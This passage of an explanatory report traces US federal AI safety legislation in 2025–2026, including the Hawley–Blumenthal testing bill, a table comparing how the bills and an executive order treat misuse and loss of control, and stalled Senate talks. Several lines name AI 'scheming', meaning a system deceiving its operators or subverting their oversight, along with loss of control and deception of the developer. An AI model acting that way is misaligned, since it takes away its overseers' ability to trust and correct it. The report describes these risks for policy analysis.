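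Public alarm grew in September after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, but the talks stalled. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. That left little time, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

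### The bill that came first

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory testing before any of these events, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act they introduced in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which also oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The bill lists dangers including weaponisation by adversaries, loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators or subverts their oversight.

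| Text | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Weaponisation by adversaries | Loss of control and scheming |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Hacking | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control and autonomous crimes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same weapons and cyber weapons | Loss of control, autonomous crimes and deception of the developer |
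| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Probably, as part of catastrophic harm | Loss of control is the main concern |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Biological and nuclear threats | Not in Cruz's description, and no text published |

Every published bill in the table covers loss of control, but the president's order does not. One likely reason the bills cover it is that Obernolte and Trahan could borrow wording from California's law, which their definition closely follows.

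### Security, innovation and events

Zweifel-Keegan thinks national security concerns had begun to erode the laissez-faire approach in Congress. The record supports this, but the innovation frame persisted. Trump's order has both "innovation" and "security" in its title, and objections about competitiveness preceded the cut in the review period. Obernolte and Trahan justified pre-emption by citing "international competitiveness" and wrote a comparison of benefits and risks into their safety standard. Officials could justify examining frontier models on security grounds, but the innovation frame still influenced how much they asked of developers.

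The timing suggests that events moved Washington more than framing did. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have put catastrophic risk under a security department, but it did not advance. The administration acted after Mythos, and a bill on shutting down models appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Child-safety bills also advanced without a security frame, partly because real children had been harmed. Party control mattered too, because a Republican could now support oversight without opposing his own president. Zweifel-Keegan mentions rumours that Obernolte had worked with the White House on the draft.

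Events explain the content of these measures less well. Mythos showed that a model could be dangerously good at hacking, and Trump's officials wrote an order about hacking. But Cruz chose to speak of biological and nuclear threats, which senators already knew how to treat as national security matters, even though the events that had alarmed Washington that year involved hacking and a loss of control.
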